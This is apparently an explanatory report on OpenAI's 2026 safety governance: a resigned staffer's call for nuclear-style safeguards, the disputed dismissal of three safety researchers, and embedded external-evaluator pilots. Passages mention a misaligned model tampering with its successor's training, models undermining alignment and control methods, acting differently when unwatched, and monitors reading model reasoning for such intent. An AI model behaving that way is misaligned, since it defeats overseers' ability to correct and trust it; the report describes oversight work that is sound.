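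The safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted frontier labs to be more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor or protecting a financial system from collapse. This complaint is more specific than one about "culture", and OpenAI could address it by hiring people with that experience.

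Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow much more from industries that already manage serious hazards. Robinson also proposed that, before building significantly stronger systems, they develop a science that can establish whether a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching. The second proposal is far harder, and the nuclear comparison doesn't extend to it. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, but nobody can yet do the same for a large model, so extra layers of protection might all fail against the same unexpected behaviour.

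Robinson did not think particular rules or new laws would be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Marshall, who watched a long interview with him, summarises his basic argument as a call for government regulation. Robinson probably considers regulation necessary but insufficient, because he also argued that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies. His colleagues were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider major changes.

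Robinson helped draft OpenAI's main rulebook, yet he puts great weight on culture. Critics had said the 2025 version left too much to the company's judgement. How well such a rulebook works depends on the people who apply it, and Robinson now thinks they are in too much of a hurry. He also described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. If so, few people there can remember what OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in July 2023, and anyone who reorganises a team has little institutional memory to draw on.

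OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The pauses and the cancelled launch support this reply, but each followed a failure or a bad test result. OpenAI is therefore describing a more careful version of the method Robinson criticised, and it does not explain why that method is still safe enough.

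Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信*, a Chinese report on the essay, quotes a proposal that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but readers don't need it to judge whether the monitoring had failed to stop a model. Robinson's account also doesn't fully support the view that OpenAI puts products first, because he called his former colleagues smart people who try to make good choices. He blamed haste and inexperience, which can do as much damage as indifference.

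### The researchers dismissed in October

Two days before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

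CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its first statement, accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers replied in a four-page open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, denying any wrongdoing and warning that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

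| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | A pattern of misconduct by all three, with no details about him |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email; she had that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it | The same pattern, with no details about her |
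| Balesni | He worked on keeping models easy to monitor, with support from executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | The same pattern, with no details about him |
| Motive | Balesni believes they put safety before the company's near-term interests | The decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

The quotation in the last row comes from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. An internal memo praised the three researchers for their contributions to safety and denied any retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

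Wang's account gives OpenAI some support, because the reason she reports for her dismissal concerns an executive's email, not METR. She admits that she opened a sensitive message, but calls it a mistake and says she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI may therefore have had separate grounds for each dismissal. Korbak's account is harder to reconcile with the company's. If his job was to talk to METR, OpenAI's case against him depends on what he told METR and whether a clear rule forbade it. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, which would make a "clear violation" hard to establish.

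The three also denied leaking anything to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra's design might make the model harder to monitor. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. By 11 October no outside review had tested either account. Achiam, who had left in July, thought safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that the type of information mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not said enough to justify such a drastic step.

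Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may have frightened the remaining staff. Wang thought the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Cautious employees will talk less if they don't know what their colleagues did wrong, because they can't tell which conversations are still safe.

### Leaks, resignations and ratings

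Much of what outsiders know comes from employees. Leaks revealed the closure of Mission Alignment and the concerns about Astra's design. Staff can also see disorder, such as the messy reorganisation of alignment teams that Wired reported in August 2026, long before it affects a published document. But contented employees rarely talk to reporters, so leaks make most companies look worse than they are.

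Resignation letters have the advantage of being signed, but money affects who writes them. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy pointed out that under OpenAI's terms at the time, former employees who explained why they had resigned could lose millions of dollars in shares. A former employee's silence was therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied. Since October 2026, current employees' silence has also been hard to interpret. If complaints become rarer, OpenAI may have improved or its employees may have become more afraid.

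Rating schemes such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade several developers on the same questions, which allows comparisons that someone who has worked at only one lab cannot make. A rating based on published policies will reflect a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but it may miss a reorganisation that leaves every policy unchanged, as most of OpenAI's closures did.

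### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers can examine a model directly, but until recently they often saw only the finished version, shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented such assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or add evidence for them. These assessments came with restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw written reasoning, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish.

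Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside a lab before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, because they are affected by whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester who receives only a finished model can learn almost nothing about these company practices, which is where the effects of closing a team would probably appear.

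In September 2026, leaders of frontier labs promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promise might have little effect if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The same conditions determine what a lab's own safety team can achieve.

OpenAI signed agreements with its first four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, under which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, the equivalent of two people for a year. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control, during training, in tests and when OpenAI's staff use them. They will also check whether a monitor could detect such intentions in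 a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception.

These terms are better than METR's in June in at least one respect. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its report can find out what it was not allowed to see. But its access is "scoped", meaning limited to agreed subjects, whereas Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise.

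Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and credited OpenAI for acting voluntarily. He agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under a White House accord but not that promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. That is still possible, since a company has practical reasons to test such an arrangement on a small scale first.

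In their October letter, the three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR is one of the four assessors in the pilot. Critics of the pilot would say that its limits on access partly confirm the second fear, although they cannot show that the limits were connected to the dismissals.

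OpenAI also has a protocol for discussions between assessors and employees. Assessors could learn things from these discussions that no model test would show, such as whether staff know who is responsible for a warning now that their old team has gone. The discussions' value will depend on whether employees feel free to talk, and Korbak's colleagues have heard him say he lost his job over the way he talked to METR.
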